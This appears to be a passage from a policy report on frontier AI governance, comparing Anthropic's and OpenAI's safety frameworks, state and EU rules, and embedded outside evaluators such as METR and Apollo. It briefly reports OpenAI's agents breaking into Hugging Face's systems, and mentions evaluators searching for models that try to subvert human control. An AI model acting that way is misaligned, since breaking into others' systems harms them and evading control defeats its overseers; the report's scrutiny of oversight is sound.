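Results that fall just short of a threshold are still a problem, even though the consequences of crossing it are now milder. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated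 from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, and a figure above two would not by itself have shown that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, which has other conditions. But readers of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

### What outsiders can enforce

Critics object that a company free to judge each case leaves outsiders nothing to enforce. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays complaints from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing decisions that had put the company at a disadvantage, such as delaying Mythos. But nobody could have held Anthropic to those decisions, and a future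 chief executive might make different ones.

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They describe three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind its competitors. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the risk. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the third, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They also value the risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

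Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest promises it could have added with little difficulty, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level.

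Their preference for honesty is reasonable, but Karnofsky's account suggests that unreliable promises have some value. If embarrassment drove much of the work on safeguards, a promise to pause could have influenced Anthropic even if the company would eventually have broken it. Changing the policy also took Karnofsky about a year, so the old commitments slowed Anthropic down. However, people who have seen a company drop one promise have less reason to believe its next one.

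### Who has the last word

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's experts draft each risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate and what to do about the models it covers. The officer also interprets the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

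OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also leaves the decision to the company's leadership, which can reject the internal advisory group's recommendations or decide without the group. The board can reverse the leadership's decision. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* doubts that either the group or the board would successfully oppose the leadership. It also calls the framework's thresholds vague. One covers models that help novices make biological weapons, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether this means 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. The commentary also accuses OpenAI of ignoring an earlier promise to have its results independently audited. Since 2025, OpenAI has promised outside review only for releases that it thinks warrant it.

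The law adds outside supervision, but leaves the main decisions to the developers:

| Framework | Who decides about a model | Who can step in | Who can change the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, in some cases | Board, after consulting the trust |
| OpenAI's framework | Leadership, advised by an internal group | Board | Leadership, advised by the same group |
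| EU code of practice | Developer | The EU's AI Office | Developer, which must notify the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | State attorney general | Developer, which must publish its reasons |

The EU code comes closest to a binding rule. Signing is voluntary, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. A signatory must define in advance how much risk it will accept, and may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must also normally use independent evaluators. So Anthropic has agreed in Europe to something like the promise it removed from its own policy, although it writes the criteria and judges whether it has met them.

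California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't prescribe capability thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar publication requirements. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

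A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) describes its version as applying the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations, and adds that some of its internal practices go beyond them. Calvin complains that Anthropic's version contains no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Regulators may therefore be unable to enforce the thresholds that get the most public attention.

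### Evaluators inside the companies

If neither company policy nor the law takes the decision away from the developer, outside experts might at least make a bad decision harder to hide. In September 2026, Amodei said that evaluators working inside AI companies should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

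Ten days later, Anthropic announced its terms with METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six can't share this work even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

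Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower agreements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

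Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

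Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible evaluators but has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes a similar criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), noting that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to its employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Restrictions on interviews matter because a worried employee may know which test to distrust, and may not want the company to know she is talking to evaluators.

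Redactions can also leave outsiders with a conclusion they cannot check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He may be right, but the redactions would benefit Anthropic even if he were wrong. McCandlish added that the assessment was separate from the new programme of embedded evaluators, so it is not a test of METR's current terms.

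Redaction can be less extensive. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of four developers, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions except what METR noted in the text.

Evaluators may also lack time to read what the companies show them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes an earlier investigation of OpenAI, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. Two METR employees and another researcher had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they considered much less reliable than people.

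The companies also choose their evaluators, which gives them the same opportunity as choosing among five scoring methods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, and the company's policy requires the trust to approve the reviewers of its risk reports. These conditions help, but an evaluator that wants access to the next model still has a reason not to offend the company. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners, and their agency can order it to change its practices. METR can publish a conclusion that a model is too dangerous to release, but Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether to release the model.
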